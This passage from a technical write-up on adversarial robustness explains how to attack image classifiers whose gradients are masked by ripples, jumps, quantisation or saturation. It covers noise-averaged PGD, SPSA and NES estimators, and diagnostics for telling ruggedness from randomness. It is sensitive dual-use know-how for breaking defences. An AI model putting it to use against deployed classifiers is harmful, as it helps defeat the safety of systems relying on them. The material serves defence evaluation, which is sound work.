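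For the same number of gradients, two steps with 16 samples each will together gain more than one step with 32 (86% of an ideal step against 58%). This advantage disappears once most values have reached the edge of the budget, because those values should then stay there and each wrong sign moves one of them back.

When smoothing shrinks the slope, the attacker needs far more samples. At σ = 0.3, the trend sin(10x)/10 has a smoothed slope of 0.011 at x = 0, but the ripple still gives each sample a standard deviation of about 7.1. The attacker would need about 1.6 million samples to reach the 2% error rate that 200 samples give when the slope is 1.

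For a loss with Lipschitz constant K, the bound of Duchi and colleagues limits the root-mean-square error of the gradient averaged over m samples to K/√m, whatever the noise scale or the number of pixels. In the straight-line example K = 11, so the bound for 16 samples is 2.75, and the actual error is 1.8. The error of the score-function estimator, however, can grow without limit as σ shrinks.

An evaluator can check whether m is large enough on a real network by computing the averaged gradient twice with independent noise and comparing the signs. In the example, the signs of two averages of 16 samples agree 59% of the time, and those of two averages of 200 agree about 95% of the time. Agreement near 50% means the signs are almost random. High agreement shows only that m is large enough for the chosen σ, since an average at a badly chosen σ can be just as repeatable.

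### How far the noise moves an image

The noise scale σ describes the change to one input value, but the change to the whole image is much larger. For an image with d input values, the squared length of the noise is the sum of d squares that each average σ², so the length is about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 8/255, this is 0.031 × 55.4, or 1.74. A perturbation that moves every value by the full budget of 8/255 has the same length, so each noisy copy is about as far from the current image as the attack may move the image from the original. This holds for images of any size, since both lengths grow with √d.

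The length of the noise vector varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Nearly all copies therefore lie at a distance of 1.70 to 1.78 from the image, in a thin shell with almost no samples inside it. In each copy, about 32% of the values move by more than the budget. The attack is still valid because the budget applies to the attacked image, not to these copies.

In any one direction chosen beforehand, however, the noise typically moves the image by only σ. A full-budget attack travels 1.74 along its path, while noise of 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.031 along the same path, about 1/55 of that distance. A trend that persists over the whole path easily survives this much blurring. A large σ is dangerous mainly because the noise in all the other directions combined makes the image grainy, and the classifier's gradient on a grainy image may have little to do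 with its gradient on a clean one.

### Published noise scales and their units

Eustratiadis and colleagues used σ = 0.05 in all their experiments. They chose this value by plotting the model's accuracy under attack against σ. The attack was weaker when σ was much lower or much higher. The smaller dips in the curve changed from run to run because of the random noise, but the lowest accuracy always came near 0.05. This supports a σ of roughly 0.05, but not that exact value. The best value may also differ between defences, since it depends on how wide their ripples are.

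Wu and colleagues found that the best σ differed between ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 255, it was about 15 when they made adversarial examples on ResNet-18 and about 20 when they used DenseNet-161. They made these examples to fool other networks, so the same values may not be the best for attacking a defended network directly.

Tramèr and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues instead set σ equal to the budget, 8/255. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, uses a similar sampling radius of 0.03. Setting σ equal to the budget is a convention, since the width of a network's ripples does not depend on how far the attacker may move, but it does scale the noise to the distance over which the attacker needs a trend.

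| Source | Published σ | Equivalent in levels out of 255 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | Direct attack on a defence |
| Pintor and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | Direct attacks on defences |
| Liu and colleagues | 10/255 | 10 | Fooling a hidden model |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 and 20 | 15 and 20 | Fooling other networks |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues | 0.05 | 12.75, or about 3 | Direct attacks on defences |

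The last row has two values because Eustratiadis and colleagues say that 0.05 suits "normalized images", a term with two common meanings. The term can mean dividing every colour value by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. A σ of 0.05 is then 12.75 levels, or 1.6 times the budget. It can also mean subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A σ of 0.05 after that step is about 0.0125 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is about 3 levels, or 0.4 times the budget.

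The fourfold difference determines whether their σ is larger or smaller than 8/255. Comparing the two requires checking in the released code whether the program adds noise before or after standardising the colours. Pintor and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining every input value as a number between 0 and 1.

### Published sample counts

Eustratiadis and colleagues chose m = 16 noisy copies after testing values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, combined with the same values for n, the number of draws of a defence's own randomness. On the four randomised defences they tested, accuracy fell little further beyond m = n = 16. That setting uses 256 gradients per step, so the test doesn't show that 16 gradients are enough. For a deterministic defence, where n = 1, m = 16 gives only 16 gradients.

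The group also reports that 32 samples of either kind alone did not match the two averages together. But this compares 32 gradients with 256 or more. For one input value, the variance of the combined average is

$$\frac{A}{m}+\frac{B}{mn}$$

where A is the variance between noisy copies after averaging out the defence's randomness, and B is the average variance that this randomness causes at a single copy. Raising n reduces only the second term. For a fixed total of mn gradients, the variance is therefore smallest at n = 1, provided that the defence makes new random choices for every copy. By this formula, 256 noisy copies with one draw each should be at least as accurate as 16 copies with 16 draws each. The grid stopped at 32 and so did not include this option.

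For attacks on hidden models, Liu and colleagues recommend m = 10 samples, or 20 if time allows. Wu and colleagues found that more samples raised the success rate at every budget they tried and brought the averaged gradient closer to that of the target network. Against k-winners-take-all, evaluators have used between 300 and 20,000 samples per step. Using this many samples makes the attack slow. With 300 samples at each of 100 steps, it takes 30,000 evaluations per image. The SecML-Torch tutorial turns this part off by default because it takes so long.

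### Theorem 1 and what it guarantees

Theorem 1 is the bound that Eustratiadis and colleagues prove for the loss estimate. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the whole loss as a function of the image, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\big|\hat L_\sigma(x)-L_\sigma(x)\big|\le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4d\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2K\ln(1/\delta)}{3m}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.05, m = 16 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 2.5K. A full-budget perturbation has length 1.74, so it can change the loss by at most 1.74K. So at the paper's settings, the bound allows an error larger than any change the attack could make to the loss. Reducing the bound to a tenth of 1.74K would take about 3,000 samples.

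The estimate itself is much better than this suggests. A standard inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise gives

$$\big|\hat L_\sigma(x)-L_\sigma(x)\big|\le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

which is 0.034K at the same settings, or about 74 times smaller. It does not contain d.

The standard inequality also avoids an assumption that fails for images. Theorem 1 requires x to be within distance 1 of the origin, and its proof bounds the losses of the noisy copies. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7, and Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Both the standard inequality and Theorem 1 need a Lipschitz network.

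An accurate estimate of the loss can come with a poor estimate of its gradient. In the straight-line example at σ = 0.003, the average of 16 losses is typically within 0.002 of the smoothed loss. The average of the 16 corresponding slopes is typically off by 1.8, even though the slope of the smoothed loss is only about 1. The ripple barely changes the loss, but it is steep enough to dominate the slope. The K/√m bound is the relevant guarantee for the averaged gradient.

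### Changing the noise scale during the attack

A fixed σ is a compromise if the best amount of smoothing changes as the attack proceeds. Xu (2025), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, starts with strong smoothing and reduces it at each step t:

$$\sigma_t=\sigma_0\,\beta^t+b$$

Here σ₀ sets the initial noise, β is slightly below 1, and b keeps σ from falling to zero. The method estimates gradients from function values alone and exaggerates high values before smoothing. Xu shows that a larger σ reduces the steps needed to get close to a peak of the smoothed function but moves that peak further from the original function's peak.

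Xu maximised a function with two peaks and found that a schedule that lowered σ from 3 to 0.1 came closer to the higher peak than any of five fixed values between 0.1 and 3. Xu also attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier on 100 images, trying to make it output the class to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The schedule succeeded on 78% of the images, while the earlier fixed-σ version succeeded on 47% with perturbations of similar size. The decaying part of σ fell from 0.1 to about 0.005 over 3,000 steps. These σ values are for pixel values between −1 and 1, so they are about twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

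The schedule alone does not explain the gain. An older method that also lowers σ in stages failed on all 100 ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, Xu's fixed and decaying versions both succeeded on every image, and the schedule only reduced the average perturbation length from 1.76 to 1.67.

An attacker who backpropagates could use the same schedule, but the minimum b would matter more. Most methods of this kind reduce σ towards zero to reach a peak of the original function. On a rugged loss surface, this would bring back the misleading gradients, so σ should stay above the width of the ripples (0.00215 in the straight-line example). The schedule may also help less than it does in Xu's attacks, which penalise large perturbations but have no fixed budget, so they can search far from the original image. Under a budget of 8/255, the attack stays close to the original, so a σ that suits the first step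 is more likely to suit the last.

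## Networks with jumps or flat regions

Averaging gradients over noise works against ripples in the loss because the slopes of a continuous loss add up to its total rise. If the loss jumps, part of the rise happens at single points, where backpropagation gives no slope. Layers that round their values cause jumps, as do layers that switch units on and off, such as k-winners-take-all. The averaged gradient can then be zero or point the wrong way, and changing σ or taking more samples will not correct it.

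### Two losses that defeat averaging

The simplest loss with a jump is the step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it has no derivative. Gaussian noise η has zero probability of moving the input exactly to 0, so every sampled gradient is zero and so is their average. But the smoothed loss is the probability that x + η is at least 0, which is Φ(x/σ) and increases with x. At σ = 0.05, its slope is 8.0 at x = 0 and 4.8 at x = 0.05. The attacker should therefore move right to increase the loss, but the averaged gradient gives no direction.

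On the step function, PGD therefore stalls. On other losses it moves the wrong way. Take

$$L(x)=2h\left\lfloor \frac{x}{h}\right\rfloor-x,\qquad h=0.01$$

where the brackets round down to a whole number. This loss falls with slope −1, and at every multiple of 0.01 it jumps up by 0.02. Over each stretch of 0.01 it therefore loses 0.01 and gains 0.02, so the overall trend has slope +1.

Every sampled gradient is −1, so the averaged gradient is −1 for any σ and m. An attacker at x = 0.505 with a budget of 8/255 would move left and lower the loss by 0.029, although moving the same distance right would raise it by 0.029. The table compares the averaged gradient with the exact slope of the smoothed loss, which depends on where x lies between two jumps.

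| σ | Averaged gradient | Slope of the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −1.00 to 6.98 |
| 0.002 | −1 | −0.65 to 2.99 |
| 0.003 | −1 | 0.33 to 1.68 |
| 0.005 | −1 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 0.05 | −1 | 1.00 |

From σ = 0.003 upwards, the averaged gradient has the wrong sign at every x. Smoothing itself works well, since the smoothed loss is almost a straight line by σ = 0.005, but the averaged gradient is a bad estimate of that loss's slope.

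The error would show in the mean loss of the noisy copies, which would fall from step to step when the attack should be raising it. The forward passes already give these losses. Computing the average gradient twice with fresh noise would not reveal the error, because both averages would be exactly −1.

### The term for the jumps

The correct slope needs one extra term for each jump. Suppose that the loss jumps by J_k at position a_k. Subtracting a step of height J_k at each a_k leaves a continuous function with the same slopes as L between the jumps, and the averaged-gradient formula holds for that function. Each step that we subtracted contributes the slope of a smoothed step, which is the Gaussian density at the distance from x to the jump:

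$$L_\sigma'(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[L'(x+\eta)\big]+\sum_k J_k\,p_\sigma(a_k-x)$$

In the example, jumps of 0.02 occur 100 times per unit of length, so at σ = 0.05 they contribute 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the averaged gradient. The average slope contributes −1, so the total is +1.

With d input values, the loss jumps along surfaces instead of at points. Let S be the set of these surfaces, n(z) the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at z, and J(z) the change in the loss on crossing in the direction of n(z). Then

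$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(x+\eta)\big]+\int_S J(z)\,n(z)\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dS(z)$$

The integral pushes x across nearby surfaces towards the side with the higher loss. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) proved a general version of this formula for variational inference, which fits a simple probability distribution to a complicated one. The paper also addresses why the extra term is needed even though the surfaces have zero volume and noise never lands on them. Moving x changes how much of the noise falls on each side of a surface, which changes the average loss.

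*Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) gives a one-line version of the counterexample of Lee and colleagues. The function to maximise is −θ²/2 plus the average over the noise of a step that is 1 when θ plus standard Gaussian noise is positive and 0 otherwise. The averaged gradient is −θ, so an optimiser that follows it settles at θ = 0. The correct gradient is −θ + φ(θ), where φ is the standard normal density, and it is zero at about θ = 0.37. Between 0 and 0.37 the two gradients have opposite signs.

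Both papers offer a fix. Lee and colleagues estimate the extra term by sampling points on the surfaces. This is practical for short programs in which each "if" statement tests a linear condition, because every surface is then part of a known plane. It would be much harder for an attacker, who would have to locate the surfaces created by thousands of rounding or switching units across many layers. Khajwal and colleagues replace each step with a steep smooth curve and optimise the resulting program. An attacker can do something similar with BPDA.

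### Estimating the slope from loss values

The score-function estimator includes the jumps without any knowledge of where they are, because it uses only loss values. The attacker draws m lists of noise, runs the network on x + η and x − η for each, and computes

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{2m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\eta_i\,\big(L(x+\eta_i)-L(x-\eta_i)\big)$$

If the loss is higher at x + η than at x − η, the pair pushes x towards x + η, whether a slope or a jump caused the difference. At the edge of the step function, each pair gives |η|/(2σ²), which averages 8.0 at σ = 0.05, the correct slope. For the loss with slope −1 and upward jumps, the estimate from one pair has mean +1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging sixteen pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, so the estimate nearly always has the right sign.

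These examples have one input value. With many, the method becomes expensive, because each pair measures the change in the loss along only one random direction. For a linear loss with slopes a₁ to a_d, a pair's estimate for value i is

$$\frac{\eta_i}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\eta_j=a_i\,\frac{\eta_i^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\eta_i}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\eta_j$$

The term with a_i has the correct mean. The remaining sum has mean zero, but it contains the effects of all the other input values. If the slopes are similar in size, the standard deviation of this sum is about √d times the slope the attacker wants to measure. Averaging m pairs divides that standard deviation by √m, so the attacker needs m comparable to d before most signs are right.

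The next table gives the gain from a PGD step on a linear loss whose slopes all have the same size, as a share of the gain from a step with every sign right. One backpropagated gradient gives 100% for such a loss.

| Pairs per step | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet at 299 × 299 pixels (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 15% |

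### Attacks that use only loss values

Despite these figures, the estimator works well against undefended networks. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used it to attack classifiers when they could observe only the outputs. They call it NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method they took it from. Their attack uses pairs of noisy images to estimate the gradient of a chosen wrong class's probability, then takes PGD steps with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps.

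NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each, using a median of 11,550 evaluations of the network. The network was Inception-v3, which normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so measuring one gradient by changing each value in turn would take over 500,000 evaluations. NES uses far fewer because it doesn't need an accurate gradient at any one step. Errors partly cancel over many steps, and a small fraction of the best possible perturbation is usually enough to defeat an undefended network, though it may not be enough for a defended one.

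Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the same classifier using only the predicted label, which is a step function of the image and so has no useful gradient. They replaced the probability with the rank of the target class, averaged over copies of the image with uniform random noise added. This average changes gradually as the image approaches the boundary between two classes. Far from any boundary it is constant, so they started from an image of the target class and moved it towards the original in stages. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but it needed a median of 2.7 million evaluations, over 200 times as many as with probabilities.

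SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is a close relative that evaluators often use to test defences. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack. In place of Gaussian noise, it moves every input value up or down by a fixed amount δ at random. With v for the list of +1s and −1s, each pair gives

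$$\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

For each input value, the SPSA estimate is on average the slope of the loss between −δ and +δ, with the other values randomly moved up or down by δ, so it includes any jump within that range. SPSA smooths the loss slightly differently from Gaussian noise, but its sampling error grows with d in almost the same way. For a linear loss with gradient a, the expected squared error from one pair of loss evaluations is (d − 1)‖a‖², compared with (d + 1)‖a‖² for Gaussian noise.

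Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against a defence that JPEG-compresses each image before classifying it. Compression rounds the image data, so the defence has no usable gradient. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network reduced ImageNet accuracy to 15% at a budget of 2/255, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. On PixelDefend, where backpropagation fails because the chain of operations is too long, SPSA reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% to 10% at 8/255. This is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, although the two groups used different versions of the defence.

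SPSA can also help check whether a defence masks gradients. If gradients are informative, an attack that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them. On an adversarially trained network, Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check, with 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. That check used 8,192 samples at each of 40 steps, or more than 300,000 per image. A run with fewer samples would be weak evidence, because sampling error alone could make SPSA do worse than PGD, even on a network that masks its gradients.

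Some defences add small random noise to the network's outputs to try to make comparisons of losses unreliable. *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes such a defence and discusses its effect on NES. If the noise adds an independent error with standard deviation τ to each loss, a pair's estimate gains an error with standard deviation τ/(√2 σ) for every pixel value. With τ = 0.01, this is 0.14 at σ = 0.05 but 71 at σ = 0.0001. Output noise therefore mainly stops attacks that compare nearly identical images. An attacker can respond by using a larger σ or by averaging over more pairs, since the errors have mean zero.

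### Evidence from physics simulators

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), a robotics paper, gives the most detailed comparison of the two estimators on losses with jumps. It studies programs that simulate physical systems and also compute derivatives of the outcome with respect to the controls. Collisions and friction make the outcome jump. The paper proves that the score-function estimator stays unbiased under such jumps, but its proof that the averaged gradient is unbiased requires a continuous simulation.

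In one experiment, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the slope improves the transfer until the ball misses the bar. The averaged gradient drove the ball past this point because no sampled slope reflects the sudden drop in transfer when the ball misses, and the optimiser never recovered. The score-function estimator accounts for that drop, and with it the optimiser stopped at a safe distance. In another experiment, a paddle had to bounce balls to a target. The controller trained with averaged gradients still missed many balls, while the one trained with the score-function estimator learned to return them from different starting positions.

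Making the jumps continuous does not necessarily help. Suppose that a ramp one millionth wide replaces each upward jump in the earlier sawtooth example. The loss is then continuous, so the averaged gradient is unbiased. But only one sample in 10,000 lands on a ramp, where the slope is about 20,000, and all the others return −1. With m = 16, every sample returns −1 in 99.8% of cases, so the average is exactly −1 and the spread of the samples does not reveal the error. The attacker would need tens of thousands of samples per step to get the right sign reliably. Suh and colleagues call this effect "empirical bias".

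The score-function estimator has the opposite weakness. Suh and colleagues bound its variance by a quantity that, for an attack on a single image, becomes

$$\frac{B^2 d}{m\,\sigma^2}$$

where B is the largest absolute value of the loss. Steep slopes do not appear in this bound, but the number of input values does. Their simulated controllers had few parameters (21 for the paddle), so they could afford the estimator much more easily than an attacker with 3,072 pixel values.

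They also propose mixing the two estimates:

$$\hat g=\alpha\,\hat g_{\text{averaged}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_{\text{score}}$$

Near a jump, the averaged gradient is wrong, but its measured variance can be zero. Choosing α only to minimise measured variance would therefore favour the averaged gradient there, so the method lowers α when the two estimates differ by more than a set tolerance.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the failures near jumps. They found, however, that the tolerance needed separate tuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. They replace it with a test of whether the sampled gradients vary enough to explain how much the loss values vary. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the test trusts the averaged gradient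 if

$$v\ge 2(1-c)\,\frac{V}{\sigma^2}-2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

where v is the variance of the sampled gradients, V the variance of the sampled losses, ḡ the averaged gradient, and c a tolerance that they set to 0.3.

At the edge of the step function with σ = 0.05, the right side is 140 and v is zero, so the test correctly rejects the averaged gradient. For the loss that falls with slope −1 and jumps upwards, the right side is −0.58 and v is also zero, so the test accepts an averaged gradient with the wrong sign. The test can't detect this error because the formula uses only the size of ḡ, and slopes of −1 and +1 spread the loss values equally. An attacker would do better to check whether the mean loss rises after a step.

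Jumps do not always cause serious problems. On three standard simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and a four-legged one, Onoda and colleagues found that choosing the mixture by variance alone worked at least as well as the method that guards against jumps. How much jumps distort the averaged gradient depends on how much of the overall trend comes from them. Evaluators have broken k-winners-take-all with averaged gradients, even though its loss has many jumps.

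### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of language models on local devices, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and can therefore mask gradients. They state that attackers easily get round this with EoT, with attacks that use only the network's outputs, or with adversarial examples made on a full-precision copy. They describe no experiment testing the claim about EoT.

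For EoT, the claim contradicts the survey's own explanation. If the derivative is zero at every sampled point, the average is zero too, whatever random change to the input the attacker averages over. Consider a loss that rounds x to one of 16 levels between 0 and 1, spaced 0.067 apart, as a layer with four-bit values might. Averaging this loss over noise with σ = 8/255 gives a smooth curve whose slope is between 0.97 and 1.03 away from the two ends, but the averaged gradient is still zero. The survey's other two methods don't depend on derivatives of the rounding, so they can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about a network that rounds its final scores very finely, where backpropagation gives nothing useful but comparing losses still works.

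The argument applies only if the network rounds values that depend on the input. Many quantised networks round only their weights, which stay fixed during an attack, so the loss still varies continuously with the image and ordinary gradients exist. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with quantised weights showed no apparent robustness, while quantising the activations (the values that pass between layers) masked the gradients.

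The networks in that study still returned gradients because their software used a straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity function on the backward pass, as BPDA often does. Averaging these gradients over noise can give a nonzero result, but only because of the substitute derivative. The substitute can also be inaccurate. Against networks with one-bit weights and activations, SPSA was a stronger attack than the basic iterative method (a forerunner of PGD), which used the substitute gradients.

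Comparing losses also fails if the images are so close that they fall on the same step. ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, often failed against the fully quantised networks in the same study, probably because changing one pixel slightly seldom moves an activation to a new level. SPSA changes all the pixels at once and by a larger amount. As with ripples, σ must therefore be large enough for the noise to cross several steps.

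Sampling gradients at random points has the same limit when it is used to measure robustness instead of to attack. CLEVER estimates a network's robustness from gradients at many randomly altered copies of an image. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that this sampling is likely to escape small regions with masked gradients, but treats a rounding layer as a separate problem, because automatic differentiation cannot compute the gradient of a staircase function.

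Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced vanishing gradients in some quantised networks to the way signals pass through the trained network, rather than to rounding. They addressed this with temperature scaling, which rescales the network's values without changing which class it predicts. Gradient attacks then succeeded almost every time without averaging over noise.

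### Saturated outputs

A loss can also be flat because the network is extremely confident. Classifiers compute a score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with exponentials. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than the others, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it rounds these probabilities to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then exactly zero.

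Defensive distillation produces networks with flat regions. It trains a classifier to copy another network's probabilities, dividing the logits by a large constant, the temperature, during training. The finished classifier omits this division, so its logits lie far apart. If the largest logit exceeds the others by 200, a small amount of noise hardly changes the gap, so the gradients at all the noisy copies of the input are zero and their average is also zero.

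The score-function estimator does not help here, because the losses at x + η and x − η are both zero. It can fail at a smaller lead than backpropagation does. In single precision, the computed loss typically rounds to zero once the lead passes about 17, while parts of the gradient can stay nonzero until the lead is about 100. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attack that backpropagates may still work with these tiny derivatives.

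The cure is to attack the logits directly, for example by maximising the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This difference changes with the image however confident the network is, and it has an ordinary gradient. Pintor and colleagues tested the cure on a distilled classifier of handwritten digits, using 100 test images. The original attack left 95% robust accuracy, and the same kind of attack on the logits left 1%. (The paper gives the budget as 0.5 in its main text and 0.3 in its appendix.)

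Their check for rugged loss surfaces did not flag this network, because the loss was constant around the test images. Two other checks did. One detects gradients that are exactly zero. The other removes the budget and tests whether the attack then succeeds. It always should, because an attacker without a budget can replace the picture with one of another class, but the original attack failed on all ten images.

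Pintor and colleagues found that the choice of loss made the same difference to a stronger attack, AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The distilled network's robust accuracy was 99% when AutoPGD used the cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used a loss based on differences between logits.

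## The attack step by step, for fixed and randomised defences

Averaging over 16 noisy copies multiplies the computation for each attack step by 16 and helps little when the loss surface is smooth. An evaluator therefore first checks whether the surface is rugged.

### Signs of a rugged loss surface

The most automatic check is the unstable-predictions indicator, the 100-point test with which Pintor and colleagues flagged k-winners-take-all. For s = 100 points x₁ to x_s within 0.001 of the image x, it computes

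$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{|L(x)-L(x_i)|}{|L(x)|},\;1\right)$$

The indicator flags the image if V(x) is at least 10%. Pintor and colleagues run the indicator on ten images before the attack and report a problem if it flags any of them.

Of the nine classifiers tested, the indicator flagged only k-winners-take-all and a defence that randomly transforms its input. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise removed both flags. An evaluator can therefore rerun the indicator on the averaged loss to check whether the averaging has worked.

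A network can pass this test and still have misleading gradients, because the indicator measures changes in the loss, not in its slope. In the earlier example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), moving up to 0.001 from any point near x = 0.5 changes the loss by at most about 2%, so the indicator does not flag a problem. But the slope has the wrong sign at 47% of points. Comparing the input gradients at a few neighbouring points would reveal this directly.

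The indicator also can't distinguish ruggedness from randomness. If a defence makes new random choices for each of the 100 points, the loss will vary even if the surface is smooth for any one set of choices. An evaluator can classify the same image several times to see the effect of the randomness alone. They can then fix the random choices and move the image to see the effect of ruggedness alone. Pintor and colleagues call both problems stochastic gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), uses that term only for gradients that random operations obstruct.

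Loss curves are another source of evidence. On an undefended network, the loss normally rises during PGD and then levels off. SecML-Torch's tutorial on k-winners-take-all plots the loss at every step for five images, and the attack hardly improves it.

If the loss is still rising at the last step, the cause is instead too few steps or steps that are too small. Pintor and colleagues detect this by recording the best loss so far and checking whether it improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps. An attack stuck on a rugged surface can pass this check because its best loss has stopped improving. Fixing an unfinished attack takes less computation than fixing a stuck one. One defence made of several networks had 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD but 0% against 100 steps, without any averaging.

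An evaluator can also plot the surface. Eustratiadis and colleagues calculate the input gradient g₁ at the original image, choose a second direction g₂ perpendicular to it, and plot the loss of the images

$$x+a\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)+b\,\mathrm{sign}(g_2)$$

for a and b between −8/255 and 8/255. They describe these images as lying within the attack budget, but this is not true near the corners of the plot, where values whose two signs agree move by up to 16/255. For comparison, they plot nine high-scoring defences from RobustBench, all of which have smooth surfaces.

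With 50 plotted points along each side of such a picture, neighbouring images differ by about 0.0013 per input value, so a narrower ripple looks like random scatter or doesn't appear. In their work on ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues plotted one image's surroundings over a wide range and again close up. The close-up showed the sharply curved region that single-step training had created around the image.

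### A precursor with one random step

Tramèr and colleagues used this observation to design R+FGSM. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient. R+FGSM first takes a random step of size α, then calculates the gradient at the new point and spends the rest of the budget on it:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\eta),\qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x')\big)$$

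Here η is Gaussian noise, and the attack uses only its signs. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, α is half of ε, so each input value moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction that the gradient indicates. If the two directions agree, the value ends up at the edge of the budget. Otherwise it returns to where it started, which happens to about half of the values.

On a linear loss, this would gain half as much as FGSM on average, but it did better on real networks. The table gives the share of 10,000 ImageNet images that each network misclassified at a budget of 16/256. The attacks in the table push the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, but otherwise work as described.

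| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of images without any attack, so the single gradient step had almost no effect. A random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient, which suggests that the gradient at the original image was misleading. On the other adversarially trained network, taking both steps along the gradient worked better.

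R+FGSM resembles the averaged gradient with m = 1, except that it keeps the random step as part of the attack. It works if the loss surface is rugged only close to each image. If the whole surface is rippled, the gradient after the random step is misleading too. R+FGSM is also a weak test of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier against it that was over 90% accurate under that attack, but only 18% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

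### WT-PGD line by line

WT-PGD, the attack of Eustratiadis and colleagues, combines PGD with the averaged gradient. For a deterministic defence it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the original image x. The result is the starting image x₀.
2. Make m copies of the current image x_t and add separate Gaussian noise of scale σ to each.
3. Run each copy forward through the defended network and backpropagate the loss to the input.
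4. Take the mean of the m input gradients.
5. Move every value of x_t by the step size α in the direction of the mean gradient's sign.
6. Project the result onto the attack budget around x, and return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Lines 2 to 6 amount to a single formula:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\left(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L(x_t+\eta_i)\right)\right)$$

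The published algorithm projects only onto the budget. An implementation should also clip the attacked image to the valid range of pixel values.

Eustratiadis and colleagues use a step size of α = 0.01 and a budget of ε = 8/255. A value needs four steps to move from its original level to the edge of the budget, and seven to cross from one edge to the other. A ten-step attack therefore has few steps to correct early mistakes.

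### Why the mean comes before the sign

An attacker could instead use the majority sign of the m gradients. This fails if the loss rises in short steep climbs and falls over long gentle slopes. Suppose the slope is −1 over 80% of the distance and +9 over the remaining 20%. The average slope is then +1, so the attacker should move right. But about four out of five sampled gradients are negative, so the majority sign is almost always wrong. With 16 samples, the mean has the right sign 86% of the time and the majority vote is right about 0.1% of the time. Taking more samples makes the mean more reliable but the vote less reliable.

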